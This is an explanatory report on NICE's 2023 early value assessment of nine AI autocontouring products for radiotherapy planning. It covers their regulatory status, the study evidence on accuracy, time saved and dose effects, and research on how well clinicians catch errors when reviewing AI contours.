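# NICE's early value assessment of AI autocontouring for radiotherapy planning

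## What NICE assessed and what it decided

Autocontouring software outlines organs, and sometimes the area to be treated, on the scan used to plan a cancer patient's radiotherapy. On 27 September 2023 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on treatments and technologies, allowed hospitals to use nine AI-based autocontouring products while the makers gathered more evidence over three years. A trained professional must review every outline before it is used in a treatment plan. The guidance, originally numbered HTE11, is now HTG695 in NICE's HealthTech programme, which combines its older programmes for diagnostics, procedures and medical technologies.

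### Radiotherapy planning and contouring

In external beam radiotherapy, a machine outside the body aims ionising radiation at a tumour. The radiation kills cancer cells but also harms healthy ones, so the treatment team wants a high dose in the tumour and as low a dose as possible around it. About 40% of people with cancer in England had radiotherapy between 2013 and 2019. NICE's *Information pack for draft guidance considerations* (2023), prepared for its committee, reports 134,419 treatment courses in England in the year to March 2022, with about 1.5 million visits, or roughly 11 per course. Breast cancer (35,834 courses) and prostate cancer (24,065) were the largest groups. Head and neck cancer accounted for only 7,934 courses, but these averaged about 24 visits each.

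Planning starts with a scan, usually CT and sometimes MRI, which shows the body as a stack of thin slices. Contouring means drawing two kinds of outline on those slices. The target volume is the region that should receive the dose, which includes the tumour and often tissue, such as lymph nodes, to which the cancer may have spread. The organs at risk are nearby healthy organs whose dose has to stay under a limit, such as the bladder and rectum in a man with prostate cancer. Planning software then calculates beam directions and strengths that deliver the dose to the target while sparing the organs at risk, and it treats each outline as the true edge of the organ.

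Clinical oncologists, the doctors who treat cancer with radiation and drugs, usually contour the targets. Therapeutic radiographers, who deliver the treatment, or the technologists and dosimetrists who prepare the plans may also contour the organs at risk. Outlining these healthy organs takes a doctor between 20 minutes and three hours per patient, according to National Health Executive's *Landmark AI tech slashing cancer waiting times*. Oncology was already short of staff in 2021, which was a large part of why NICE took an interest.

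Manual contouring, drawing each structure by hand, was still the most common method in the NHS in 2023. Atlas-based contouring is an older automated method. The software takes scans of past patients with similar anatomy, with the organs already outlined, stretches them to fit the new scan and copies the outlines across. Model-based segmentation starts from a statistical model of each organ's usual shape. Most of the products that NICE looked at use deep learning. Their developers train a neural network on many contoured scans, and the network marks the organs on a new scan without matching it to a past patient. Its output depends heavily on which patients' scans it was trained on and who contoured them.

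### The early value assessment

NICE normally wants fairly complete evidence before it recommends a device. In 2022 it launched a faster route, the early value assessment, for technologies that might meet a national need but lack that evidence. NICE's *Interim process and methods for early value assessment*, which set the rules at the time, allows about six months: eight weeks for scoping, nine for an outside academic team to review the evidence, and seven for writing the guidance and consulting the public. To meet that timetable, the outside team can take shortcuts, such as having one person screen the studies instead of two, and need not grade each study with a formal quality tool.

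A committee then decides on each product separately. It can recommend using the product while more evidence is gathered, restrict it to research, or advise against it. To recommend use, the committee must find it plausible that the product meets the need and acceptable for hospitals to use it before the evidence is complete, with measures to limit the risk if necessary.

The autocontouring assessment kept fairly close to this pattern. NICE selected the topic in 2022 and settled the scope in April 2023. PenTAG, a team at the University of Exeter, was the external assessment group and delivered its report in July, in time for a committee meeting on the 14th. The draft, NICE's *Artificial intelligence technologies to aid contouring for radiotherapy treatment planning* (2023), was open for comment until 24 August, and the final guidance followed on 27 September. The consultation changed little.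 Both versions include the same nine products and require professional review. In the final text, NICE allows the evidence period to end early if the evidence is sufficient, and asks about dose to the organs at risk and the tumour, where the draft had asked only about "impact on radiation dose".

The Society of Radiographers, the profession's UK body, described the draft in *AI can be used to speed up radiotherapy treatment planning* (2023) as the first NICE guidance to recommend AI as an aid to healthcare professionals. Charlotte Beardmore, the society's executive director of professional policy, welcomed the draft but added that the software was no replacement for staff.

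### The scope and the eleven products

The scope covered everyone having external beam radiotherapy planned, for any type of cancer. The comparators for AI autocontouring were manual, atlas-based and model-based contouring. The scope also allowed a comparison with no contouring, because the software can outline structures that hospitals do not routinely draw.

NICE left out adaptive radiotherapy systems, which revise the plan during a course of treatment as the patient's anatomy changes. Its clinical experts thought these would follow a different care pathway and needed a separate evaluation. NICE also left out tools that local services build from open-source software, such as Microsoft's InnerEye project.

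That second boundary is not entirely clear. One of the eleven products in the scope, OSAIRIS, comes from an NHS hospital trust in Cambridge. Its developers built it from InnerEye software with a £500,000 grant from the NHS AI Lab, according to the Cavendish Laboratory's *AI cuts waiting times for cancer patients in NHS first*. The difference seems to be that they designed OSAIRIS for free sharing across the NHS, though NICE did not say so.

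The table combines the product descriptions in NICE's final guidance, *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to aid contouring for radiotherapy treatment planning* (2023), with PenTAG's notes on regulatory status. "Directive" means the European Union's older law on medical devices, and "Regulation" means the stricter law that replaced it.

| Product (maker) | What it contours | Form | Regulatory status in 2023 |
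|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Rad Companion Organs RT (Siemens Healthineers) | Over 60 organs at risk: abdomen, head and neck, pelvis, thorax | Standalone | CE, class IIb (Regulation) |
| ART-Plan (TheraPanacea) | Over 150 structures: abdomen, brain, head and neck, thorax, pelvis | Standalone | CE, class IIb (Regulation) |
| AutoContour (Radformation) | Over 200 structures: chest and abdomen, head and neck, pelvis, brain | Standalone | Awaiting CE mark |
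| DLCExpert (Mirada Medical) | Over 160 structures: abdomen, breast, head and neck, prostate, thorax | Built into Mirada's Workflow Box | CE, class I (Directive) |
| INTContour (Carina Medical) | Over 60 structures: abdomen, head and neck, male pelvis, thorax | Standalone | Pending in July, approved by August; class not given |
| Limbus Contour (Limbus AI) | Over 200 structures across most of the body | Standalone | CE, class I (Directive) |
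| MIM Contour ProtégéAI (MIM Software) | Head and neck, thorax, lungs and liver, prostate, abdomen | Standalone | CE, class IIa (Directive) |
| MRCAT Prostate plus Auto-contouring (Philips) | Prostate and nearby organs at risk, on MRI | Built into Philips MRI systems | CE; class not given |
| MVision Segmentation Service (MVision AI) | Over 160 structures: abdomen and thorax, brain, breast, head and neck, pelvis | Standalone | CE, class I (Directive) |
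| OSAIRIS (Cambridge University Hospitals) | Up to 26 structures: head and neck, prostate | Standalone | Approval in progress |
| RayStation (RaySearch) | Over 70 structures: breast, head and neck, male pelvis, thorax, abdomen | Built into a planning system | CE, class IIb (Directive) |

All of the products contour organs at risk. NICE describes INTContour, Limbus Contour and MVision as also contouring target volumes. Several others outline lymph nodes, which the scope counts as targets. The Philips product outlines the prostate.

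The assessment covers quite different products. Standalone products take scans from whatever equipment a hospital has, while the Philips product works only with Philips scanners. Hospitals can train their own models in INTContour, and OSAIRIS was trained on data from patients at a single trust. For three products (INTContour, MIM and MRCAT), PenTAG found no report of which contouring guidelines the training had followed. Most companies update their models continually, so much of the published research covers versions that hospitals no longer get.

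### Marks, classes and the two products held back

A company needs a CE or UKCA mark before it can sell a medical device in Britain. A CE mark is the maker's declaration that the device meets European Union law. The UKCA (UK Conformity Assessed) mark is the British equivalent, and the government has extended the period during which it accepts CE marks. The checks required for a mark depend on the device's risk class, which runs from I (lowest) through IIa and IIb to III (highest). The maker of a class I device can generally make the declaration on its own, but an independent organisation called a notified body must first assess any device in class IIa or above.

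The Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC) are a separate set of NHS checks on digital products. They cover clinical safety, data protection, cyber security, compatibility with other systems and ease of use. They do not measure how well a product contours.

NICE's *EVA for medtech*, its general description of the route, requires digital products to have both the mark and DTAC approval to enter. The autocontouring scope also admitted products still working towards a mark, if they met the other DTAC standards. Even so, in July 2023 PenTAG could report DTAC approvals for only Limbus Contour and MVision, all from individual NHS trusts or customers. Philips and RaySearch had not applied. The final guidance dealt with this by allowing hospitals to use each of the nine products only once it has national and local DTAC approval.

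DLCExpert, Limbus Contour and MVision held class I marks under the old directive, but the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the UK regulator, advised NICE that most AI autocontouring products would probably belong in class IIa or higher. If that applies to these three, they had reached hospitals without the independent assessment that their proper class would require. NICE still counted the marks as valid approval. MVision AI reports that its contouring product, Contour+, is now certified under the newer regulation, and MVision AI (2025) announced a class IIa mark for its Workspace+ platform in October 2025.

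AutoContour and OSAIRIS were not on the list because neither had a CE or UKCA mark in September 2023, so hospitals could not yet use them under the guidance. The committee saw evidence of potential benefit for both, as it did for the other nine.

Radformation (2025) announced on 5 February 2025 that AutoContour had received a CE mark under the newer EU regulation, and gives its class as IIa. This removed the obstacle NICE had named, but NICE had apparently not added the product to the list by May 2026, when the guidance still showed its original 2023 date.

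The status of OSAIRIS is less clear. The University of Cambridge's undated project page, *OSAIRIS*, describes a system used at Addenbrooke's Hospital in Cambridge since October 2020 and also in Birmingham. Its developers were still working out how to offer it to other hospitals with the support that a medical device needs. The page mentions no CE or UKCA mark, and there seems to have been no public announcement of one since.

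### What the recommendation commits the NHS to

NICE set out its decision in three numbered paragraphs. Under paragraph 1.1, which covers contouring for external beam radiotherapy, the nine products "can be used in the NHS while more evidence is generated". Each product needs DTAC approval first, and they "must be used with healthcare professional review of contours".

Under paragraph 1.2, the developers or companies must confirm that they have agreements in place to produce the evidence set out in NICE's evidence generation plan. They must also contact NICE every year to confirm that the work is going as planned. NICE "may withdraw the guidance if these conditions are not met".

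Under section 1.3, the developers or companies should submit their evidence at the end of the period ("3 years, or sooner if sufficient evidence is available") in a form that NICE can use for a decision. NICE will then review it and assess whether the NHS can adopt the technologies routinely. The three years, counted from publication, ended in September 2026.

"Can be used" permits hospitals to use the software but does not require them to. Lovell, Barnish and colleagues, who all work at PenTAG, write in *NICE's early value assessment* (2025) that such recommendations carry no active funding mandate. Lovell also worked on the autocontouring report. A trust that wants the software has to choose a product, negotiate a price and pay. The guidance warns trusts to consider, when agreeing the length of a contract, that the recommendation may change. NICE's current manual, *Early-use HealthTech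 guidance assessments*, which has renamed the route, says hospitals may pay for a product with this kind of recommendation from core NHS funds, but should use it during the evidence period only if the planned evidence is being collected.

Medicines that pass a NICE technology appraisal get much firmer backing, and some devices now can too. In *Accelerating innovation*, NICE programme director Sarah Byron wrote that from April 2026 appraisals would cover selected health technologies on the same legal footing as medicines, with reimbursement across the health service. Autocontouring is not among the first topics, which are capsule sponge tests for oesophageal cancer and AI tools for identifying prostate and breast cancer, according to Digital Health's *NICE announces National HealthTech Access Programme* (2026).

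It is also unclear how firmly the conditions bind the companies. In the guidance, NICE says it "may" withdraw the recommendation if they fail to report, but in its *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to aid contouring* it says it "will". Neither statement covers a company that reports on time but collects poor data. Lovell and colleagues note that these agreements set no quality standards, and that the only clear penalty for weak data is a greater chance of a negative decision later. They also argue that early use moves the financial risk from the company to the NHS and its patients, because money spent on a product that turns out to be poor value can't be spent on other people's care.

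## Studies of accuracy and time

NICE's committee had many studies to consider when it met in July 2023, but most were small or only briefly reported. In *Artificial intelligence auto-contouring to aid radiotherapy treatment planning*, PenTAG's report for the meeting, Lovell, Robinson and colleagues (2023) screened 938 records and kept 79 reports on the eleven products. Of these, 27 were full papers and 52 were conference abstracts, which leave out most of the method.

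PenTAG examined 15 of the 79 in detail. It included all eight full papers that were mainly prospective, meaning the researchers planned the comparison before collecting the cases. Those eight covered only four products: DLCExpert, Limbus Contour, MIM Contour ProtégéAI and MRCAT Prostate. For five other products, PenTAG chose one paper each, preferring recent and larger studies. Most of these were retrospective, using scans already on file. ART-Plan and AutoContour had no full papers, so PenTAG used one abstract for each. It noted which studies were blinded but did not have time for a formal risk-of-bias assessment, which checks systematically whether a study's design could have skewed its result.

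### Four ways to judge a contour

Fourteen of the 15 studies used geometric measures, which compare the software's contour with a reference contour, usually one a doctor drew by hand. In eight, clinicians rated the contours on a scale, for example from "ready to use" to "completely unacceptable". Seven measured time. Five included a dosimetric analysis, which compares the radiation doses that result from different contours.

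The most common geometric measure is the Dice score. If A is the region inside one outline and B is the region inside the other, then

Dice = 2|A∩B| / (|A| + |B|)

where A∩B is the part that both outlines enclose and the bars stand for volume. Identical outlines score 1, and outlines that do not touch score 0.

The same error in position lowers the score more for a small organ than for a large one. If the software draws a cube-shaped organ 100 mm across with the right shape and size but 2 mm too far to one side, its outline and the correct one each enclose 1,000,000 mm³ and share 980,000 mm³, so the score is 0.98. With the same shift, an organ 10 mm across has 800 of 1,000 mm³ shared and scores 0.80, and one 5 mm across scores 0.60. CT slices for planning are often 3 to 5 mm thick, so disagreement about a single slice can greatly lower the score for a very small organ.

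There is no agreed Dice score above which a contour counts as acceptable. Strolin, Santoro and colleagues (2023), in *How smart is artificial intelligence in organs delineation?*, treat 0.8 as acceptable agreement between two radiation oncologists, but experts advising NICE doubted that one cut-off could suit every structure. In the Strolin data, a patient's average Dice score predicted a good rating from doctors only modestly, at 0.67 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The results were more encouraging in a breast cancer study, *Validation of different automated segmentation models for target volume contouring* (2024), which found a significant correlation between Dice score and clinical usability and a useful cut-off between 0.82 and 0.86.

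A high Dice score also does not guarantee a safe dose. Dice counts every cubic millimetre equally, but the dose can fall steeply over a few millimetres at the edge of the target, so an error on the side of an organ facing the tumour matters much more than the same error on the far side. *Implementation of a Commercial Deep Learning-Based Auto Segmentation Software in Radiotherapy* (Radici, Ferrario and colleagues, 2022) reports an example in the parotids, the large salivary glands in front of the ears. Limbus Contour's outlines of the parotids were similar in shape and position to the doctors'. But when the team recalculated the dose from the doctors' treatment plans using the software's contours, the mean dose rose from 32.4 to 36.9 gray (Gy, the unit of absorbed dose) in the right parotid and from 29.0 to 33.3 Gy in the left.

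The biggest discrepancy in that study came instead from differing definitions of bowel. Limbus outlined the whole lower abdominal cavity, whereas the doctors stopped where the loops of intestine ended. As a result, 289.4 cm³ of bowel received 45 Gy on the software's contours, compared with 10.4 cm³ on the doctors'. Neither definition is exactly a mistake, but a planner who missed the difference would be using the wrong dose-volume figure.

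### Accuracy and time in the main studies

In the broadest study, by Strolin and colleagues, doctors in Bologna outlined organs by hand in 111 patients across six body regions, and at least six months later corrected MVision's contours on the same scans. Outlining by hand took a median of 25 minutes. The software took 2.3 minutes and the corrections 10, about half as long in total. The doctors gave scores of 4 or 5 out of 5 in 87% of their ratings. The median time saved ranged from 6.9 minutes in the female pelvis to 21.5 in the abdomen, but in three cases correcting the software's contours took longer than outlining by hand.

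Contours that doctors in this study drew from scratch overlapped the software's with a median Dice score of 0.81 to 0.83, depending on slice thickness. When the doctors started from the software's contours, their edited versions overlapped the originals at 0.98 to 0.99. They therefore seem to have left in place quite a lot that they would have drawn differently themselves. Strolin and colleagues interpret this as better consistency between doctors, which is reasonable, but automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output despite signs that it is wrong, could produce the same pattern.

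For Siemens's AI-Rad Companion, PenTAG relied on a study by Ginn, Gay and colleagues (2023), *A clinical and time savings evaluation of a deep learning automatic contouring algorithm*. They compared contours in 100 past head and neck or pelvic cases and timed contouring in 20 new ones, assigning the tasks in random order. Editing the software's contours took 11.8 minutes less per patient than contouring by hand, a saving of 43.4%, which implies that manual contouring took about 27 minutes. Physicians rated 240 structures and found over 95% usable as they were or after minor edits. Eleven needed major revision or had to be redrawn from scratch. In a conference abstract on the evaluation, Ginn, Gay and colleagues (2022) describe the software as a prototype. Three of the eight authors worked for Siemens Healthineers.

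The savings were much larger in the one study that PenTAG found for OSAIRIS. Oktay, Nanavati and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of deep learning to augment image-guided radiotherapy*, used 519 pelvic and 242 head and neck scans, most of them for training and 178 for testing. Outlining nine head and neck organs by hand took one expert reader about 87 minutes per scan and a radiation oncologist about 73. Correcting the software's version took 5 minutes, a reduction of 93%. For 13 of 15 structures, the software differed from the experts no more than the experts differed from each other. The exceptions were the left and right submandibular glands, the salivary glands under the jaw.

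All of these comparisons are with manual contouring. AI contours are clearly more accurate than atlas-based ones, but they can save little time. Lovell and colleagues' review for NICE reports that in 2020 Van Dijk and colleagues tested DLCExpert in 104 Dutch head and neck patients. An expert needed 36 minutes to correct atlas contours and 34 to correct AI contours, while a beginner needed 59 minutes for atlas contours and 54 for AI contours. Accuracy improved more, with the Dice score for the thyroid rising from 0.60 to 0.83 and the average error in mean dose to the glands falling from 1.9 to 0.9 Gy. The test may have favoured the atlas method, because staff often started from atlas outlines when drawing the "manual" reference contours.

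Zabel and colleagues got a clearer result from a smaller task, contouring the bladder and rectum. Drawing and editing together took 15 minutes by hand, 11.4 with an atlas and 6.1 with Limbus Contour, an AI tool. The atlas produced a first draft slightly faster than the AI did, but its draft needed twice as much correction.

Two studies tested products trained on local patients. Duan and colleagues (2022) trained INTContour on 84 prostate cases from their own centre in the United States and tested it on 23 more. In a blinded comparison, the reviewer preferred the human contour in seven cases and the AI contour in three, and could not choose in the other 13. The resulting doses differed significantly only in the bladder, which received less under the AI plan. Almberg and colleagues (2022) tested a RayStation model on 30 women with left-sided breast cancer after RaySearch had trained it on 170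 cases from two Norwegian centres. Of the healthy organ contours, 72% needed no correction and 2% needed major correction. Of the target volume contours, 14% needed no correction and 15% needed major correction. Almberg and colleagues estimated that the model saved about 45 minutes per patient, but they did not measure the time.

Hague and colleagues, working in the UK, reported the clearest failure. They trained DLCExpert to contour head and neck organs on MRI and tested it in 38 cases, using scans from three kinds of machine. Observers scored the contours from 1 (good agreement) to 7 (gross error). The average score was 1.4 on diagnostic scans, 1.9 on planning scans and 5.4 on scans from an MR-linac, a treatment machine with its own MRI scanner. On the MR-linac scans, the Dice scores for the two submandibular glands were 0.10 and 0, meaning the software had put the glands almost entirely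 in the wrong place. The patients' anatomy was no more unusual in these scans, and only the type of image differed.

### The range of 3 to 80 minutes

NICE's guidance says AI autocontouring saved 3 to 80 minutes in published studies. The lowest and highest figures match those of Radici and colleagues, who studied three patients with each of four cancers. They found savings of 80 minutes per case for head and neck cancer, 7 for breast, 4 for prostate and 3 for rectum. NICE warns that published savings did not always account for review and editing, but Radici and colleagues included this time by adding the doctors' review to the software's running time before comparing the total with manual contouring.

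The time saved varied mostly because manual contouring took much longer in some cases than in others. The 80-minute saving was a 65% reduction, so these doctors were spending about two hours contouring the 15 organs of a head and neck case by hand. Rectal cases involved four organs and took less than 20 minutes by hand. Only about 6% of radiotherapy courses in England are for head and neck cancer, so the largest saving is a poor guide to the time saved for an average patient.

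Other reported savings are larger because they exclude editing time. In a 2020 study of Limbus Contour, Wong and colleagues reported that contouring took 0.4 minutes with the software against 21.3 manually for prostate, and 0.6 against 26.6 for head and neck. In *Implementation of deep learning-based auto-segmentation for radiotherapy planning structures* (2021), they noted that these times did not include any editing a clinic might have to do.

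NICE also quotes its clinical experts as estimating a saving of 10 to 30 minutes, but the source of this figure is unclear. In the written answers that PenTAG collected from eight experts, 10 to 30 minutes is roughly the time they spent editing AI contours, and none of them estimated the time saved. They may have given a separate estimate at the committee meeting, or the two figures may have been mixed up. One expert had seen no benefit so far, and another said that clinicians saved little time because technical staff drew the healthy organs anyway.

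The studies that included editing time suggest that savings in routine work are at the lower end of the experts' range. Ginn found a saving of just under 12 minutes, and Strolin's medians differ by about 13. Kiljunen and colleagues used MVision for 30 prostate patients at six clinics and saved 12 minutes on average. Walker and colleagues used DLCExpert at three centres and saved 6 minutes for prostate and 16 for head and neck.

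### Where the software failed

Autocontouring repeatedly did poorly on the same structures, whichever product the researchers used. Most are small: the pituitary gland, the optic nerves and the chiasm where they cross, the cochlea in the inner ear, the seminal vesicles, and the penile bulb at the base of the penis. It also did poorly on the oesophagus, which is long and thin. The pattern is clearest in the male pelvis, because several teams measured the same organs there. The table gives the mean Dice scores that Duan, Kiljunen, and Kuisma and colleagues reported against manual contours. Kuisma's team tested the Philips product on 65 Finnish patients.

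| Structure | INTContour, CT (Duan) | MVision, CT (Kiljunen) | MRCAT, MRI (Kuisma) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bladder | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Rectum | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Prostate | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Seminal vesicles | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Penile bulb | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.69 |

Three products' scores agree to within 0.02 on the large organs, and all drop sharply on the small ones. Part of the drop comes from how the score is calculated, as the cube example shows, and part comes from the images. Radici and colleagues, who reported a score of only 0.39 for the penile bulb, note that CT generally lacks the contrast to show it clearly, and the MRI product did score higher on it.

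Arithmetic only partly explains the low scores for small structures, because doctors also noticed problems with these contours. Users of Limbus Contour graded how much editing each structure needed, from 1 (minimal) to 5 (significant). Most structures averaged 2 or less, but the optic chiasm averaged 3.4. *Automated Organ Segmentation for Radiation Therapy* (2024), a Korean comparison of two products, found mean Dice scores of 0.70 for both across the head and neck, but 0.37 and 0.44 for the left cochlea. Large organs were sometimes contoured wrongly too. Ginn's outliers included bladders drawn too big and spinal cords cut short.

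The experts who advised NICE had seen the same in practice. One estimated that 90% to 95% of AI contours in the head and neck would be accurate. They added that staff learn where a given product tends to fail and so correct its contours faster.

### "Likely to be clinically equivalent"

The committee concluded from this evidence that AI autocontouring is "likely to be clinically equivalent" to drawing contours by hand, and quicker, as long as a professional reviews and edits the result.

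There is decent evidence that AI autocontouring is quicker than manual contouring. Nearly all the studies that timed the whole job, including editing, found that it saved time. NICE's committee calls AI "consistently quicker" even with review and edits, but its assessors, PenTAG, were less confident and warned that manual editing might cancel some or all of the time saved. The committee had no full paper that measured time for four of the nine products that NICE allowed (ART-Plan, INTContour, MRCAT and RayStation).

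Whether the contours are "clinically equivalent" is harder to test. None of the 15 studies followed patients to see whether they had more side effects or lived as long. Most compared *unedited* AI contours with manual ones, while the committee's conclusion is about contours that a professional has checked and corrected. If the checking works, the final contour is one a clinician has approved, so it should be more or less equivalent to a manual one. The conclusion therefore depends at least as much on the reviewer as on the software.

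The published scores may also slightly overstate the products' accuracy. Most samples had fewer than 100 cases, and researchers often did not explain how they chose the cases. A sample of typical patients would miss problems the software has after surgery or with unusual anatomy. Van Dijk, Duan and Almberg all tested models trained on patients from the same centres, which may have raised the scores, but experts told NICE that hospitals mostly use the products without retraining them. However, a single doctor sometimes drew the reference contour, so a low score could reflect the doctor's error.

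Coverage is also narrow. Eleven of the 15 studies included the head and neck and ten included the pelvis, but only one covered the abdomen. PenTAG counted three UK studies, but its own table lists one of them, Almberg, as Norwegian, which leaves Hague and Oktay. PenTAG thought the results would apply reasonably well to Britain because the task is so technical. This seems right for anatomy, but less so for how long British staff take.

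Many papers did not give a version number, so hospitals may not know whether the results apply to the version they would buy. The abstract that PenTAG used for ART-Plan, by Blanchard and colleagues, compared two versions in 100 head and neck cases. Training on 21,000 cases per organ instead of 6,000 raised the share of usable submandibular gland contours from 50% to 92%.

ART-Plan also has the weakest case of the nine approved products. Its six abstracts are favourable, and in one of them correcting the contours took 2 minutes, compared with 30 minutes for drawing them by hand. But readers can check almost nothing about a study's method from an abstract, and the committee reached the same verdict on ART-Plan as on DLCExpert, which had seven full papers. On 4 August 2023, three weeks after the committee met, Doolan, Charalambous and colleagues published *A clinical evaluation of the performance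 of five commercial artificial intelligence contouring systems*, a full paper that compared the systems on a shared set of scans and included systems from the makers of ART-Plan and AutoContour. NICE's final guidance in September still listed those two products as having no full-text evidence.

### Studies since the guidance

Later researchers have fixed some of these weaknesses. In *Clinical Implementation and Evaluation of Auto-Segmentation Tools for Multi-Site Contouring in Radiotherapy* (2023), Heilemann, Buschmann and colleagues in Vienna had experts rate contours from three commercial tools and manual contours in 100 patients, without knowing which was which. The team also recalculated the doses. Søbstad and colleagues studied time savings using AI contours that clinicians had adjusted, since that is how hospitals use them, and allowed for variation between clinicians.

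Research on RayStation has moved from contours to whole treatment plans. In *Prospective blinded clinical evaluation of a fully automated workflow for prostate radiotherapy* (2026), oncologists who had not drawn the original targets judged plans under randomised labels. The paper gives the exact software release and contouring model, which many of the papers before 2023 did not. The model omitted some structures, including the small bowel and the penile bulb.

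*Inverse treatment planning using deep learning-based organs at risk in radiotherapy* (2026), a small prospective study of head and neck cancer, provides the most direct new evidence on dose. The researchers had the planning software use AI contours of the healthy organs and found only small differences in dose to the targets and the organs. They suggest that planning without manual correction might be possible, but say that a larger study must confirm this.

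That would be a real change from what NICE allowed in 2023, and one small study in one part of the body isn't enough to justify it. The newer work makes the committee's view of the software seem better supported, especially on dose, but the main gap in the evidence remains. The 2026 review *Salivary glands auto-segmentation in head and neck radiotherapy* still describes whether these tools spare the glands or reduce side effects as an open question, and still advises against using their contours without expert review.

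## Why a clinician must review every contour

NICE requires a professional to review every AI contour and edit it if necessary, and asks for continued reporting of contouring errors and adverse events. Staff should tell patients that AI is in use and explain what the professionals do. Reports of adverse events with any medical device go to the MHRA through its Yellow Card scheme, and some of the companies provide their own tools for reporting errors.

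UK professional guidance already called for a check of every contour, whether a person or software had drawn it. A consultant clinical oncologist usually does this, although several people can be involved in signing contours off. When AI has drawn the contour, the reviewer may be the first person to study the scan, rather than the second as with a manual contour.

AI may also change who checks the contours. In *A multi-centre real-world evaluation of AI-assisted organ at risk contouring*, clinical oncologists reviewed all the manual contours, but dosimetrists were the first to review 43% of the AI contour sets and clinical oncologists 38%. The first reviewers judged that about a fifth of the AI sets needed more than minor edits. NICE's rules allow this division of work, since its scope lists radiographers, technologists and physicists as suitable reviewers alongside oncologists.

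### The safety record

None of the 15 studies that PenTAG examined in detail reported an adverse event. In NICE's information pack, PenTAG says this is mostly because a qualified clinician had to approve every contour and could redraw by hand any structure the software got wrong. The committee noted that its experts had reported none either, and it considered the risk "likely to be low" with professional review.

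That may well be true of the software and the reviewer together, but these studies were unlikely to detect harm. Many compared contours on scans already on file, so a bad AI contour could not have hurt anyone. PenTAG also found many reports of individual contours that were unusable or would have led to a dangerously high dose to a healthy organ. Carina Medical, the maker of INTContour, gave the example of software that mistook the bladder for a kidney.

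PenTAG then searched five years of safety alerts from the MHRA and from MAUDE, the US regulator's database of device problems. It found two, dated July 2021 and February 2023. Both were about dose tracking in RayStation's wider planning system, and its autocontouring was not at fault. RaySearch said a June 2023 release would correct the problem.

This is only weak reassurance, because an alert depends on someone recognising a fault and reporting it. Clinicians may see no reason to report a bad contour they have redrawn, and they can't report one they missed. PenTAG does not describe searching radiotherapy departments' reports of treatment errors and near misses, where a missed contouring error would be more likely to appear. Its search therefore can't show how often a wrong AI contour has affected treatment in the UK.

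### When a wrong contour changes the dose

Vaassen and colleagues (2021) tested how much contour errors affect the radiation dose to healthy organs in 20 people with lung cancer. They outlined the healthy organs in the chest by hand and with DLCExpert, then made a third set by correcting the software's contours. Planning software made a treatment plan from each set, and the researchers measured the dose each plan would give to the organs as drawn by hand.

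On average, the plans differed by less than 1 Gy, or by less than 1% for measures based on volume. The dose differences due to the software's contours were no larger than those that arise when one person contours the same patient twice. But PenTAG reports in NICE's information pack that the heart, lungs or spinal cord would occasionally have received more than the clinical limit.

Vaassen and colleagues proposed that how carefully a reviewer checks the heart contour should depend on whether the heart overlaps the planning target volume, which is the target plus a margin for movement and positioning errors. If it does, the reviewer should check the contour fully and correct it; otherwise, a quick check is enough. With overlap, the mean heart dose differed by a median of 0.2 Gy, and by up to 1.7 Gy in 95% of cases. Without overlap, the figures were 0 and 0.5 Gy.

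The maximum dose to an organ was more sensitive. For organs within 1 cm of the planning target volume, it differed by a median of 1.5 Gy, and by up to 4.7 Gy in 95% of cases. For the lungs, which are large, Vaassen and colleagues thought only obvious, large errors needed correcting.

The rule seems sensible, but it is based on data from only 20 patients. It also concerns the mean heart dose, so it may not protect against a small area of very high dose. And it still requires someone to look at every heart contour, if only briefly.

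### How well reviewers correct errors

Review protects patients only if reviewers notice errors and correct them fully. Automation bias can lead them to accept a wrong contour. Anchoring is a related problem, in which the first outline a person sees influences where they judge the edge to be. *Next-Generation Segmentation in Radiotherapy* (2026), a review of the field, notes that people are especially likely to trust AI contours in this way because the contours already look complete and plausible.

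*Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy* (Guberina, Khouya and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative experiment, from Essen in Germany. Thirteen physicians corrected target volumes on scans of people with bladder cancer. Each physician saw the same ten cases in three sessions, starting each time from a different algorithm's outline without knowing which algorithm had made it. To see whether the final outline depended on the starting one, the researchers had chosen 13 short stretches of outline where two of the algorithms disagreed by more than 5 mm and nearby landmarks such as bone showed the correct position.

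The starting outline had quite a strong effect on the corrected one. In 151 of 169 comparisons (89%), the outline that started further from the correct position also ended further from it. On average, about 70% of the original error remained after correction. The most effective physician left 43%, and the least effective removed essentially none. Physicians with at least two years' contouring experience did somewhat better than those with less. In 119 of the comparisons, physicians made larger changes to the worse outline, so they often seem to have seen a problem but stopped correcting too early.

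A second opinion may not correct a wrong outline, because reviewers who start from the same one tend to err in the same direction. When Guberina and colleagues merged the 13 physicians' outlines into a consensus, about 62% of the error remained.

These figures probably overstate the problem for ordinary organ contours. The researchers picked places with large errors. The outlines were also of targets, which can include tissue with invisible cancer cells and so have no clear edge on the scan, whereas the edge of a lung or bladder is often visible. The study tested adaptive radiotherapy, which NICE left out of its assessment, and the algorithms transferred an outline from an earlier scan, partly guided by AI contours of nearby organs. Correction did reduce the share of test areas with an effective dose below 95%, from 38% to 23% with a 3 mm safety margin. With a 7 mm margin, 8% remained below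 that level after correction.

In *Clinical validation of AI‐assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning*, Arjmandi, Sebzari and colleagues (2025) studied Limbus Contour, one of the NICE products, in more ordinary conditions. Two oncologists contoured 15 prostate cases by hand and later edited the software's outlines of the same cases. Editing the AI contours brought the two doctors' target volumes into closer agreement, raising the average Dice score between them from 0.78 to 0.89. But compared with a reference agreed by three specialists, the edited contours were generally no more accurate than the manual ones for the target and rectum. Arjmandi and colleagues suggest automation bias as one possible reason, though they did not test it directly. After replanning, every plan met the hospital's dose criteria.

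Few researchers have planted errors to see whether reviewers miss them. *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools* describes a very small test. One physicist reviewed ten patients' contours and caught half of the errors. A software bug then forced the team to restart with five patients and a single error. Some scan slices were missing, and none of the physicists noticed. At an earlier step in the same workflow, a radiation therapist pointed out every planted error aloud, but then got distracted and approved all the scans.

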